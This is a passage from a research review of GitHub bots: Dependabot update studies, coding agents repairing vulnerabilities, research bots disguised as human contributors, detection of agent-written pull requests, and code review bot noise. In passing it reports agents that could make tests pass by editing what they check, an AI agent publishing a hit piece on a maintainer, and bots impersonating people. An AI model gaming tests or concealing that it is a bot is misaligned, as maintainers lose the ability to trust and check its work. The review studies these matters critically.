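There is still a good case for merging when the tests pass. These pull requests usually change just a version number and some lockfile entries, and a maintainer learns almost nothing from reading them because the changes that matter are in the dependency's code. Release notes can help, but Dependabot failed to supply them in about a quarter of the pull requests that He and colleagues studied. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the typical project's 204 pull requests would take 51 hours. A maintainer who spends that time improving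 the tests instead will probably catch more problems, including ones unrelated to dependencies. If a bad update gets through, it is often easy to revert.

This argument is strongest for a well-tested project where a failure would be easy to undo. It is weak for a project that handles payments and has few tests, since the first sign of a bad update might be missing money. It also doesn't cover malicious releases, which can pass everyone's tests and still steal passwords. GitHub gave this risk as its reason for not building automatic merging into the new Dependabot. One developer said in the survey that automatic merging was "something that basically already happens when I merge such PRs". At least for that developer, clicking merge recorded a named person's approval but added no review.

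### Security updates

Maintainers might act faster on security updates and check them less, because leaving a dependency alone is riskier when it has a publicly known flaw. *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (Alfadel, Costa and colleagues, 2021) examined these updates in 2,904 JavaScript projects between 2017 and 2020. Projects had merged 65 percent of the 13,003 pull requests that were no longer open, with a median wait of one day. Most of the rest had become unnecessary. A newer pull request had replaced 51 percent of the unmerged ones, and in 30 percent someone had already updated the dependency. Failed tests accounted for only 3 percent.

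These were pull requests from Dependabot Preview, which could merge its own updates if a project allowed it and the tests passed. Some of the 65 percent were therefore merged without a human decision at the time. The built-in bot had no such option. Mohayeji and colleagues studied it in 978 JavaScript projects and found a merge rate of 57 percent. They think automatic merging explains most of the difference, and suggest maintainers may also have been wary of a bot they hadn't turned on.

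The studies disagree on whether maintainers act faster on dangerous flaws. Alfadel and colleagues found that severity made no significant difference to how quickly projects merged an update. The factors that mattered were the share of earlier security updates the project had accepted, whether automatic merging was on, and how active the project was. Mohayeji and colleagues found that a low-severity flaw was 2.3 times as likely as a critical one to remain after a year. Their evidence is better on this question because they tracked each flaw whether or not it was ever fixed, and counted fixes made by any means, while Alfadel and colleagues compared only updates that projects eventually merged.

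Projects fixed 53 percent of the 4,978 vulnerabilities by merging Dependabot's update and 30 percent by hand, and left 16 percent unfixed. About half of the bot's fixes were merged within a day, while half of the manual fixes took at least a month and a half. Manual fixes may have involved harder cases, so the gap doesn't show that merging the bot's update would always have been quicker, but it is large enough to support the case for merging promptly.

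In 133 of roughly 2,400 merged updates, a bug in how Dependabot edited the lockfile left a vulnerable version in the project. A project's tests would usually miss this, because they check whether the software works, and software with a security hole usually does. Mohayeji and colleagues reproduced the bug and found that GitHub's security alert stayed open after the merge, so a maintainer who went back to the alert could have noticed the problem.

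The study also found 213 reasons that maintainers gave for turning updates down. In 50 cases, the GitHub repository was only a copy of a project that its developers managed elsewhere, so Dependabot was sending pull requests to a place where nobody reviewed them. This ownership gap follows fairly directly from switching on a bot without asking who will read its output.

He et al. found that maintainers merged about 75 percent of security updates, a slightly higher share than for regular updates, but took longer to merge them. The mean wait was 3.5 days in projects using version updates at the time and 8.2 days in the others, compared with 1.8 days for regular updates. In the first group the median was about four hours, so a minority of slow merges caused most of the delay there. In the survey, 73 percent of developers said they prioritized security updates, but some flaws may not seem urgent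 to them. One developer wanted the bot to ignore vulnerabilities in development tools that never run in production.

### Why some projects dropped the bot

Of the 1,823 projects, 206 (11.3 percent) had stopped using version updates, including 26 belonging to Octokit, the official client for GitHub's API. Only 27 of the 206 gave reasons. Nine complained of too many notifications, seven wanted related updates combined into one pull request, and seven used package managers that Dependabot didn't handle properly. Three wanted automatic merging, and three said the bot used too much of their CI allowance.

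These projects mostly still wanted automatic updates. About two-thirds moved to another tool, usually Renovate, which could already group updates and merge them automatically.

Many of the projects that kept Dependabot reduced its activity. Maintainers in 43 percent of all the projects had changed settings that affect the number of notifications, and 336 projects had set Dependabot to check less often. When maintainers changed the limit on open pull requests more than three months after adoption, they lowered it nearly two-thirds of the time. Maintainers chose ambitious settings at first and cut them back a few months later, which suggests that they had underestimated the work.

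### Dependabot in 2025 and 2026

GitHub has since added the most requested feature. Its documentation page *About Dependabot version updates* describes a setting that groups several dependencies into one pull request. The GCToolkit project had been checking for updates every weekday without grouping. In a blog post about the project, GitHub points out that ten available updates meant ten pull requests, ten CI runs and ten review notifications. Grouping can reduce these to one of each, but when the tests fail, someone has to work out which of the ten updates is responsible.

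Dependabot now pauses and notifies maintainers when they stop interacting with its pull requests. This limits how many unread requests pile up, a problem Greenkeeper could cause, though maintainers who weren't reading the pull requests may also miss the notice.

Projects still mostly set up automatic merging themselves, by writing a workflow or installing a separate app. Such tools had merged 8 percent of the pull requests that He and colleagues studied. In *feat: add support to dependabot's compatibility score*, a contributor to one of these tools proposed letting it use that score. A rule that merged any update scoring above 95 percent would accept one with five passes out of five and reject one with 94 out of 100, even though the first score is based on far fewer results.

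Other changes help maintainers decide which alerts need attention and who should deal with them. Since February 2025, GitHub (2025) has shown an estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit each vulnerability. Only about 0.5 percent of vulnerabilities have an estimate above 50 percent, so a maintainer with 200 alerts can start with a handful. GitHub's *Dependabot alert assignees are now generally available* (2026) announced in March that projects could assign an alert to a particular person with write access. This makes someone responsible for the follow-up before anything goes wrong, but only if somebody makes the assignment and the person accepts it.

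Dependabot can change a version number, but it can't rewrite the code that the new version breaks. In April 2026, GitHub extended alert assignment to coding agents, so users can assign a security alert to Copilot, Claude or Codex (*Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation*, 2026). The agent studies the flaw and how the project uses the library, opens a draft pull request, and tries to fix any tests that fail. Users can assign the same alert to several agents and compare their fixes. GitHub warns that the fixes may be incomplete or cause new problems, and tells users to review them before merging.

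Luo and colleagues tested how well agents do this kind of repair. They built 203 tasks from 4,660 update-bot pull requests in which a person had to change the code or tests before the project merged them. One task involved glob, a library for finding files. Version 10 no longer offered a function under its old name, so a developer had to change both the line that loaded the library and the line that used it.

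For each task, Luo and colleagues confirmed four things:

- The original project passed its checks.
- It failed the developer's updated tests once they upgraded the library.
- It passed those tests when they added the developer's repair.
- The repair failed without the upgrade.

The last check ruled out tasks that an agent could pass without upgrading anything. The agents got an instruction to upgrade and up to an hour to work, but they never saw the developer's repair or the updated tests.

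The best setup, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed 100 of the 203 tasks. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.5, so agents can probably do better now. The tasks were also harder than ordinary updates, because each had needed human work. Instructing the agent to read the migration guide, search the whole repository for affected code and test its changes raised the best setup's success rate by 15 percent in relative terms.

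When agents failed, they had often fixed only some of the affected files. Luo and colleagues used the hidden tests to check for this, but a maintainer usually has only the project's existing tests, which may not cover the files the agent missed. An agent that can edit those tests can also make them pass by changing what they check. A maintainer used to merging Dependabot's version changes whenever the build passes would need to read an agent's pull requests much more closely, including any changes to the tests.

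## Repairnator and tool-recommender-bot: bots that posed as human contributors

Bots were repairing code several years before coding agents existed. In 2017 and 2018, researchers in France and Sweden ran Repairnator, a bot that monitored open-source Java projects for failed tests and tried to write a fix before the developers did. It submitted its pull requests as Luc Esape, an invented software engineer with a profile picture.

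A second research bot, tool-recommender-bot, also used an account that looked human. Both teams believed that maintainers would judge a declared bot unfairly. If maintainers do turn down good work because it is labeled as a bot's, people who use coding agents have a reason to hide that they use them.

### From a failed build to a pull request

*How to Design a Program Repair Bot?* (Urli, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes Repairnator's three automatic stages. Repairnator first collected recent builds from Travis CI and kept those with at least one failed test, ignoring builds that failed for other reasons, such as code that did not compile.

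It then downloaded the same version of the code, compiled it and ran the tests on its own machine to see whether they failed there too. In 2017, it reproduced 3,551 of 11,523 test failures, or 31 percent.

For each failure it reproduced, the bot ran three existing repair programs, which searched for a code change (a patch) that would make the tests pass. Nopol looked for faulty or missing conditions, such as a check for "less than 10" that should be "10 or less". NpeFix dealt with crashes caused by missing values, and Astor tried many small edits.

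A patch can pass the tests and still be wrong. Suppose a shop's software should accept orders of up to 100 items but rejects anything over 10, and the only test is an order of 50. A patch that makes an exception for exactly 50 items passes, but a customer who wants 51 still can't buy them. Researchers call this overfitting. In 2017 Repairnator found patches for 15 bugs, but the team proposed none of them because, according to Urli and colleagues, they all overfitted the tests.

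So, as a last step, a team member read each patch and opened a pull request only if the patch looked like something a person would write. This meant that a person checked Repairnator's pull requests before they reached the maintainers, unlike Greenkeeper's and Dependabot's. But the pull requests didn't name that person, because the false account hid the team member as well as the bot.

### Luc Esape's first patch

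In *Repairnator patches programs automatically*, Monperrus, Urli and colleagues (2019) wanted to show that a bot could compete with human programmers. The bot had to find a patch before the developers did, and a developer had to think the patch good enough to merge. They argued that people accept a bot's contribution less readily than an identical one from a person, so they presented the bot as Luc, an engineer in their laboratory who looked like "a junior developer, eager to make open-source contributions".

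Luc's first success came on January 12, 2018, in a copy of GeoWebCache, a program that stores map images.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:28 p.m. | A build started, and failed two minutes later with errors in two tests |
| 1:08 p.m. | Repairnator detected the failure and began looking for a patch |
| 1:18 p.m. | It found one |
| 1:35 p.m. | A team member approved the patch |
| 2:10 p.m. | The developer merged it |

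The whole process took an hour and 42 minutes, including ten minutes to search for a patch. The developer replied, "Weird, I thought I already fixed this," and thanked Luc for the patch.

Over about six months in 2018, Repairnator processed 6,173 failures and drafted 102 patches. The team proposed 12 of them, and developers merged five. That is a respectable merge rate, but it depended on the team's choice of patches as well as the bot's work. If the team had proposed all 102, maintainers would have had more than eight times as many patches to read.

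Monperrus and colleagues give two reasons why the other seven failed, but don't say how many failed for each. Some project owners never answered, probably because they didn't take outside contributions. Others asked for further changes, as reviewers normally do with a promising newcomer, but Repairnator couldn't make them.

The researchers also estimated that even this success rate would save $3.8 million worldwide, based on 12 million bugs at $400 each. The estimate assumes that bugs everywhere are as easy for the bot to fix as those in its sample. It also leaves out the time the team spent checking 102 patches and the time maintainers spent on those they didn't merge.

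### Who can sign for a bot

In May 2018 Repairnator produced a patch for Eclipse Ditto, a project for managing connected devices. Ditto crashed when it tried to shut down a message-processing component at the wrong moment. The patch added one condition so that Ditto would shut the component down only if it was consuming messages.

A Ditto developer replied that the project could accept pull requests only from people who had signed the Eclipse Foundation's contributor license agreement. Projects use such agreements to confirm that contributors have the right to hand over their code. In *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator*, Monperrus, Urli and colleagues (2018) write that the request puzzled them, since a bot can't sign anything. They asked who owns a bot's contribution and is responsible for it: whoever runs the bot, whoever built it, or whoever designed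 the repair algorithm.

The developer eventually merged the patch and thanked Luc for "going through the Eclipse process", so somebody must have dealt with the agreement. Monperrus and colleagues don't say whose name was on it. If it was Luc's, no real person had agreed to the foundation's terms.

Their question combines ownership and responsibility. Ownership is hard to assign because Nopol's algorithm generated the condition, but its designers may never have heard of Ditto. Responsibility is easier to assign because a team member read the patch, thought it was right and chose to submit it. She could have explained that decision and answered questions about it, which is most of what Bovens requires of an accountable party. She could also have signed the agreement if the pull request had come from her.

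### Fifty-two recommendations

In *Sorry to Bother You*, Brown and Parnin describe tool-recommender-bot, which they built to persuade developers to use Error Prone, a program that checks Java code for common mistakes. The bot added Error Prone to a project's build settings and opened a pull request with a short, fixed explanation. They compared this deliberately simple design to a telemarketer reading from a script. They sampled projects from Repairnator's list.

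The bot's first account was openly named tool-recommender-bot and was flagged a few hours into a pilot run. Brown and Parnin concluded that bot accounts were ineffective and switched to one that looked human. But they don't report who flagged the account or why, and any new account that sends the same message to many projects looks like spam, so the flag is weak evidence that maintainers dislike bots.

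The human-looking account also did badly. Of its 52 pull requests, developers merged two, closed ten and left 40 unanswered during the week of the study. Developers later reversed one of the two merges because Error Prone had caused problems with the project's build, which another contributor reported.

Developers left 18 comments. Five concerned formatting, because the bot had rearranged the spacing of the settings file. One developer couldn't see what had changed. Eight concerned broken builds, usually because Error Prone had found mistakes in the project's code and stopped the build. The tool was working as intended, but a maintainer who merged the pull request would have had to fix those mistakes before the project would build again. Brown and Parnin had checked that each project compiled before they added Error Prone. If they had compiled it again afterward, they would have found most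 of these failures before the maintainers did.

Other bots left six more comments. The newcomer was also a bot, but it looked like a person, so some of the comments asked it to sign a contributor agreement.

### Are maintainers biased against bots?

Both teams cited the same short study as their reason for the disguise. In *Among the Machines*, Murgia, Janssens and colleagues (2016) ran a bot that answered questions about Git error messages on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The bot posed as an ordinary user in the first run and revealed that it was a bot in the second. It worked the same way both times, but users rated it significantly more negatively when it revealed that it was a bot, according to Wyrich, Hebig and colleagues (2020) in *Perception and Acceptance of an Autonomous Refactoring Bot*.

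This is some evidence of bias, but weak evidence about maintainers. The two runs took place one after the other, so the questions and the people reading the answers may have differed. Stack Overflow readers can also ignore a bad answer, while maintainers have to deal with the consequences of merging a bad patch. That could make maintainers either more suspicious of a bot or more interested in the code than in who sent it.

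Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) ran a better-controlled test in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*. They showed 37 computer science students real pull requests from GitHub, labeling the same change as a man's work for some students and as a woman's or a machine's for others. The students were less likely to accept changes labeled as a machine's. According to *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025), some justified this by calling machine-written code "too complex and less understandable", although people had written the code.

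That is hard to explain except as bias, but the students were inside a brain scanner, had 25 seconds for each pull request, and had no project of their own to protect. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as small. It also summarizes a newer, much larger experiment by Singh and others, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labeled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect, but complexity did. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

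Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 65 percent reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones. Twenty-nine percent named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written pull request, compared with 15 percent for a human-written one. That concern is reasonable, and a fake human account makes ownership even less clear.

In the large GitHub count by Wyrich and colleagues, the merge rate for bot pull requests was about half that for people's. Humans took an average of 10.1 hours to merge a bot's pull request and 14 minutes to merge a person's. The first human response took 12.3 hours for bots and 13 minutes for people. These differences seem at first to show a strong preference for people.

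But the averages make the difference look larger than it is. Wyrich and colleagues measured it with Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two averages by how much individual cases vary. It was 0.13 for the time to merge and 0.06 for the time to first response. Even 0.2 conventionally counts as small, so the waiting times of the two groups overlapped almost completely.

Some of the delay could also be because so many of the bots' changes were library updates, which can often wait, while colleagues may be waiting for a person's urgent fix or new feature. An average of 14 minutes also suggests that many people were merging their own work or a teammate's. A fair test of bias would compare a bot's library update with the same update from a person equally unknown to the project, and these data don't allow that comparison.

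The individual bots suggest that content matters more than identity. Tool-recommender-bot, whose pull requests broke builds, fared poorly even though it looked human. The refactoring bot in the student team had a human name, Samantha Bo, and a profile picture, but it deceived no one because the students knew it was a bot. They merged ten of its 14 pull requests and rejected none. Two of the four they left open had exposed a real defect, and the students kept them as reminders. In interviews, they said they were no more critical of the bot than of one another. They had agreed to the experiment and the changes were simple, so strangers might have been harsher.

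It also makes sense to treat bots and humans differently in some ways. The students mostly checked the bot's changes for logical errors, because they knew it made them without knowing what the code was for. In a laboratory study of 28 people that Rahman and colleagues describe, telling participants that code came from a language model made them check some things more carefully and improved parts of their work. Without help, they were unreliable at recognizing machine-written code, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). A label can therefore help reviewers decide how much to trust code, and disguising a bot withholds that information.

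### Experiments on people who hadn't agreed to them

Monperrus and colleagues had a serious reason for the deception. People may judge a bot differently if they know it is one, and asking their permission first would have told them. The team also tried to limit the burden on maintainers by checking every patch, and it later disclosed on each of Luc's pull requests that Luc was a bot.

The scientific case for the disguise is weaker than it looks, though. Five merged patches from a declared bot would have been more impressive than five from Luc if developers are biased against bots. If the disguise was meant to remove the effect of that bias, the team needed a similar set of patches from a declared account to show that the effect existed, but it had no such set. Developers may even have been kinder to Luc than to an experienced engineer, because he looked like a beginner.

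This kindness is also part of the ethical objection. Many maintainers spend more time on a beginner's pull request than the change is worth because they hope the beginner will learn something and stay. A maintainer who helped Luc for that reason was teaching somebody who didn't exist. A maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, describes this practice in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, about a pull request from an AI agent in 2026. The project reserves some easy tasks for newcomers to learn from, and he considers that effort wasted on an agent.

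The more general objection is that maintainers had no chance to refuse. Four of the 21 practitioners whom Wessel and colleagues interviewed raised the ethical problem of bots impersonating developers. Another interviewee said of a bot that corrected spelling in projects that hadn't asked for it, "people want to have agency, they want to have a choice." Wikipedia expressly forbids bots to impersonate people, but GitHub had no explicit ban when Wessel and colleagues wrote in 2021.

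Repairnator did little harm. Tool-recommender-bot probably did more, because it sent more pull requests with less checking and broke at least one project's build. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes a far worse case than either, in which bots on Reddit posed as a rape victim and a domestic violence shelter worker, among others, to test whether AI could change people's minds. But even when the deception is small, disclosing it afterward can't give people back the choice to stay out.

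Researchers had other options. Huang and colleagues recruited volunteers, paid them $75 and still varied the labels. The student team agreed months in advance to work with a bot. A field experiment could combine these approaches by asking projects to agree to receive some disguised pull requests over the next six months, without telling them which ones. Fewer projects would take part, and those that did might be unusually friendly to bots. This would weaken the research, but it hardly justifies experimenting on projects that haven't consented.

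### Recognizing an agent by how it writes

Coding agents have made this kind of disguise routine, often without anyone intending it. A developer who runs an agent on a laptop usually submits the result from a personal account. Some agents add a line crediting themselves, but the developer can delete it. Projects increasingly require disclosure, but maintainers can't rely on the account name to enforce it.

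Researchers have the same difficulty. Only 1,295 of the 4,654 bot accounts that Wyrich and colleagues counted had GitHub's official "[bot]" suffix. They identified the rest through usernames, manual inspection and an earlier list. They also found seven people who seemed to be running bots from their own accounts. They would have counted a bot like Luc Esape, which had an ordinary name and few contributions, as human.

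In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) tried to identify which agent wrote a pull request from the pull request itself. The data included 33,580 pull requests from five agents (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and 6,618 from accounts listed as human. Ghaleb first removed anything that gave the agent away, such as credit lines, links and product names. AgenTag then used the remaining text and features such as the number of commits to represent each pull request as a point in a mathematical space, and learned to place pull requests from the same agent close together. It assigns a new pull request to the agent whose average point is nearest.

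Most of the results below are F1 scores, which combine the share of the system's identifications that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the agent, with common agents counting for more | F1 of 0.96 |
| Name the agent, with all five counting equally | F1 of 0.84 |
| Tell agents from humans, using all the evidence | F1 of 0.89 |
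| Tell agents from humans by title and description only | F1 of 0.85 |
| The same, in repositories absent from the training data | F1 of 0.81 |
| Notice an agent that was absent from the training data | AUC of 0.84 |

(AUC is the chance that the system ranks a random pull request from the unfamiliar agent as stranger than a random one from a familiar agent. Guessing would give 0.5.)

The code itself was of little use for identifying agents, which differ mainly in how they describe their changes. Copilot began 97 percent of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan", while Codex's commit messages were typically only about 35 characters long. Ghaleb also found that 334 of the supposedly human pull requests, or 5 percent, openly credited an AI tool. The true share written with AI is probably higher, since some developers will have removed the credit. Studies that use account names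 to separate "human" from "AI" pull requests are therefore comparing somewhat mixed groups.

These scores are good enough to help a maintainer decide what to look at first, but not to accuse anyone. Suppose agents write 100 of a project's 1,000 pull requests, and the system correctly classifies 85 percent of both agent and human pull requests, which corresponds to an F1 score of 0.85 on a balanced sample. It would correctly flag 85 agent pull requests and wrongly flag 135 human ones, so about 60 percent of the flagged pull requests would be human-written. Ghaleb likewise recommends using flags for unfamiliar agents to route pull requests for review, not to settle who wrote them.

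Accuracy also depends on the agent. When AgenTag worked from text alone, its F1 score for Claude Code was 0.45 without the self-identifying marks and 0.72 with them. The data end in July 2025, and performance on the less common agents was already falling within the seven months they cover, as the agents' behavior changed. Today's agents may write quite differently. Developers can also easily evade detection by telling the agent to write plainly, or by describing the agent's code change in their own words, which removes most of what AgenTag relies on.

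Even correctly identifying a bot tells a maintainer only which tool was used. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* separates provenance, or how a change came about, from answerability. If AgenTag had existed in 2018 and had somehow recognized Repairnator behind Luc Esape, the Ditto developers would have known that a program wrote the patch, but they would still have needed the name of the researcher who approved it.

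## Code review bots: more merges, less discussion and the problem of noise

Code review bots comment on changes that someone else has proposed, whereas the bots in the earlier cases proposed changes themselves. Once a maintainer installs a review bot, it posts under its own name on each new pull request. A person still decides whether to merge, but may check less after seeing the bot's report.

### What the bots post

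Many of these bots report test coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. If tests run 950 of a program's 1,000 lines, coverage is 95 percent. If a contributor then adds 50 lines and no tests, coverage falls to 950 out of 1,050, or 90.5 percent. Codecov, a widely used coverage bot, would post a comment showing the drop and listing the affected files. Other bots point out code that breaks the project's style rules, such as wrong indentation, or post warnings from static analysis, which looks for error-prone patterns in code without running it.

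These reports are quick and consistent, but they include only what a program can measure. If a test calls a date function with March 1, the lines it runs count as covered even if the function mishandles February 29 or the test never checks the answer. A person can notice both problems and also ask whether the project needs the function at all.

Before AI reviewers, most review comments were not about bugs. In the Microsoft count mentioned earlier, only 14 percent were. Even so, researchers found that low participation in reviews was linked to more defects after release in the user-interface toolkit Qt and the imaging toolkits VTK and ITK. That is a reason to be careful with any tool that reduces discussion.

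### What changed when projects adopted them

*Quality Gatekeepers* (Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,194 GitHub projects for a year before and a year after a code review bot's first comment, excluding the 30 days around it. All but four of the projects used Coveralls or Codecov, so this is in effect a study of test coverage bots. An earlier version, *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects* (2020), covered 1,466 projects, and the final version dropped 272 of them where the bot had become inactive. The main results were in the same direction in both versions.

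They used a regression discontinuity design, as He and colleagues did for Dependabot, and adjusted for factors such as project size and the number of pull requests received. The estimates below are approximate, converted from the original logarithmic scale, and include only statistically significant effects. Each shows how far a project departed from its earlier trend.

| Monthly measure | At adoption | A year later |
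|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | +10% | +15% |
| Rejected pull requests | −15% | −19% |
| Human comments on a typical merged pull request | +2% | about 0 |
| Human comments on a typical rejected pull request | −2% | −2% |
| Time to merge | +29% | +29% |
| Time to reject | no clear change | −29% |
| Commits in a typical merged pull request | +15% | +15% |

A year after adopting the bot, a project that would otherwise have merged 40 pull requests a month and rejected 10 would merge about 46 and reject about 8. Wessel and colleagues' estimates also include a one-time rise of 29 percent in the time to merge, probably because contributors had to go back and write tests. Their conclusion that the time to merge did not change refers only to the trend after adoption.

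The finding of "less communication" is much weaker than it sounds. Comments on merged pull requests rose by about 2 percent at adoption and then fell by about 0.2 percent a month relative to the earlier trend. At that rate, the fall takes about a year to cancel the initial rise, which is when the study ends. The model also controls for how long pull requests stay open and how many commits they contain. Both rose at adoption for merged pull requests, and both are associated with more comments, so the actual number may have risen more than the table suggests.

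Results also varied between projects. In a preliminary look at two projects that adopted Codecov in 2016, comments clearly increased in CakePHP, a framework for building websites, but did not change significantly in Julia, a programming language.

The effects on merging and rejecting are larger, but the bot may not have caused all of them. Maintainers who install a coverage bot have probably started to care more about tests, and they may rewrite their contribution rules in the same month. The researchers started with 4,767 projects and kept only active ones where the bot was still commenting, which leaves out maintainers who tried a bot and disliked it. Other automation can have different effects. Wessel and colleagues cite Kinsman and colleagues (2021), who found that rejections rose after projects adopted GitHub Actions, GitHub's built-in automation system.

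### Saved effort or lost scrutiny

If discussion does fall after a project adopts a bot, it may be because maintainers no longer have to repeat themselves. More worryingly, they may see a good coverage figure and stop asking questions.

Wessel and colleagues told 12 developers about the statistical results and asked for possible reasons. Eight said they had seen less communication in their own projects. One remembered a maintainer who always had to point out missing tests until a bot took over. Another said people were less likely to argue about a failure when a bot reported it. These answers support the optimistic explanation.

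Some of the same developers gave reasons for the pessimistic reading. Eight mentioned greater confidence in the review process, and one of them worried that developers could become "a bit overdependent on bots" and trust them too much. Two thought bot comments disrupted the conversation. If so, discussion might fall because people had stopped paying attention. Coveralls led one developer to discuss more, because he had to ask colleagues what kind of test would satisfy it. All 12 were explaining a pattern they had just heard about, so their answers are more useful as a list of possible explanations than as evidence of which is common.

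A drop in the number of comments doesn't show whether a bot has taken over routine reminders or reviewers have become complacent. Suppose reviewers write 100 comments a month, 14 of them about defects. If a bot takes over ten reminders to add tests, reviewers write 90 comments and still report all 14 defects. If they instead become complacent and write 10% fewer comments of every kind, they also write 90, but only about 13 of them report defects.

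The number of commits slightly supports the optimistic explanation. If reviewers had become less demanding, contributors would probably have revised their work less, but the number of commits in merged pull requests rose at adoption and stayed up. Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020) found something similar when projects adopted Travis CI, the testing service that Greenkeeper's users relied on. Discussion fell, but contributors made about as many commits after opening a pull request as they had before adoption. However, new commits that add tests could hide a drop in the changes reviewers ask for. Researchers could test the explanation better by reading the comments from before and after adoption and checking how often maintainers later had to fix or revert the code they merged.

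### When comments become noise

For *Don't Disturb Me*, Wessel and colleagues interviewed 21 maintainers, contributors and bot developers and sorted their complaints into 25 challenges. Noise was the most common, raised by 12 interviewees. The researchers then developed a theory of how bots create noise and how it affects a project. Ten interviewees later gave feedback on the theory. They agreed with it and suggested a few additions.

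The theory describes three bot behaviors that people experience as noise. Eight interviewees complained about how often bots acted, or when. A bot that comments within seconds of a change does little harm, because the contributor is still looking at the page. If it comments three minutes later, the contributor may get a notification, assume a person has asked something, and come back to find an automated message. Five interviewees complained about long comments full of figures and graphics in the middle of a discussion. Four mentioned actions nobody asked for, such as pull requests a bot opened by mistake after a faulty release.

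Some of this noise comes from a bot's default settings, and some from bugs. Bot developers also have few places to try out their work, so they test new versions on real projects. Eight interviewees had noticed that the problem gets worse when a project uses several bots. One had worked on a project with 30 bots that all commented independently.

People disagree about what counts as noise. A long explanation of a coverage report can help a newcomer but annoy a maintainer who has read it 200 times. It can also put off the newcomer. One maintainer feared that even one or two large bot comments might do that. A bot's developer therefore can't remove the noise just by finding the right length for a comment.

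Noise overloads people on a project with information. Interviewees said they lost track of conversations and missed important comments from other people. They also spent time working out whether a notification came from a person, and one reported wasting five minutes identifying spam. Greenkeeper's users described the same notification fatigue, but here the ignored messages can include a colleague's warning about a bug.

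Maintainers respond to a noisy bot by changing its settings, turning off its comments, redesigning it or no longer watching the repository. Changing the settings deals with the source of the problem. A maintainer who stops watching the repository gets less noise but may also miss questions from people, and the bot keeps posting for everyone else. If that maintainer installed the bot, there may be no one left who is responsible for it.

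Some people get a bot's notifications without being responsible for the bot. After one project installed Facebook's mention bot, which suggested reviewers for pull requests, a maintainer who had already left the project received several notifications. The bot could identify someone who had once known the code, but it could not determine whether that person still had a duty to review it.

Interviews can show how noise arises but not how common it is. The theory also includes no threshold for too much noise, so a maintainer can't use it to decide whether a particular bot is worth keeping.

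### One comment instead of several

A project with several useful bots might put their reports in one place. Wessel, Zaidman and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines for Developing Bots for GitHub*, describe a "mediator bot" that collects other bots' messages. They asked 32 maintainers, contributors, bot developers and researchers to help complete an unfinished story about such a bot. The resulting prototype moved bot messages out of the main conversation into a separate tab, kept only the latest result from each bot, and sorted results into groups such as warnings. Newcomers would see the messages one step at a time.

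The guidelines also suggest simpler remedies. A bot that only needs to report pass or fail can use GitHub's status display instead of a comment. A coverage bot can give the overall result with a link to the details. Participants also wanted to control when bots notified them. One wanted to hear about a pull request only after all tests had passed and the other bots had finished.

In *Together or Apart?*, Ribeiro, Nascimento and colleagues (2022) built a simpler mediator, FunnelBot, and tried it on 25 students. FunnelBot put the other bots' messages into one comment with expandable sections. Each student played a newcomer who had just submitted a pull request to a copy of Ariakit, an open-source project, and had to work out what they still needed to do. Thirteen students saw separate bot comments first and 12 saw FunnelBot first, and then the groups swapped.

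After the first task, 92 percent of the students who saw separate comments thought the information was appropriate, compared with 75 percent of those who saw FunnelBot. In FunnelBot's group, 92 percent said the information had made them more efficient, compared with 77 percent of the other group. Neither difference was statistically significant. Unexpectedly, the only significant difference was that a quarter of FunnelBot's group thought the bots' information was unnecessary, while nobody in the other group did. This may be chance, since the questionnaire had eight questions, and eight independent questions would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time even if there were no real differences.

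After trying both versions, 77 percent of the students who started with separate comments and 67 percent of the others said FunnelBot was the fastest way to find information. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that it is a viable way to reduce the mental effort bots cause. That seems plausible, but they report students' opinions about speed and no measurements of how long the students took or whether they understood the messages correctly. Most of the students had never used a bot, so the experiment also can't show whether FunnelBot would help maintainers who have been reading bot comments for years.

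### Bots that wait to be asked

A bot makes less noise if it acts only when asked. In *Autonomy Is An Acquired Taste* (2023), Ghorbani, Cassee and colleagues tested whether developers prefer this. After 12 interviews, they showed each of 56 people four pairs of imaginary GitHub conversations. Two pairs compared a bot that acted on its own with one that waited for a developer to ask, for example before writing a fix for a pull request. The other two compared a friendly bot with a purely factual one.

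People preferred the bot that waited in 62 of the 112 choices about autonomy and the bot that acted alone in 34, with the rest neutral. They also preferred the friendly bot, by 67 choices to 36. This doesn't fit well with *Guidelines for Developing Bots for GitHub*, which recommends avoiding overly human messages because thanks from a bot can seem insincere. A likely reason for the difference is that people in an experiment read a friendly message once, while maintainers may read it every day.

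How strongly people preferred a bot that waited depended on how often they used GitHub. The 20 people who used it more than once a month were almost evenly split, choosing the bot that waited 18 times and the one that acted alone 19 times. Everyone else chose the bot that waited 44 times and the other 15 times. Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that experienced developers prefer more autonomous bots, but an even split shows only that they object to them less than others do. Experience with bots made no clear difference. Only ten of the participants could name a bot they had worked with, and 61 percent were students. The study also compared different people at one time, so it can't show that anyone comes to prefer autonomous bots over time.

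In the interviews, newcomers' feelings seemed to matter most when a bot made the decision. One contributor said that if a bot rejected a first contribution, "I'm done with this project." Others said they would enjoy it less if a bot accepted their work. When coding people's reasons for their choices, the researchers described a bot that starts its own work as "accountable for these actions". Such a bot can't be accountable by Bovens's definition, because it can't justify what it did or bear any consequences. Somebody who asks for a bot's help is at least easy to identify afterward.

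### AI reviewers

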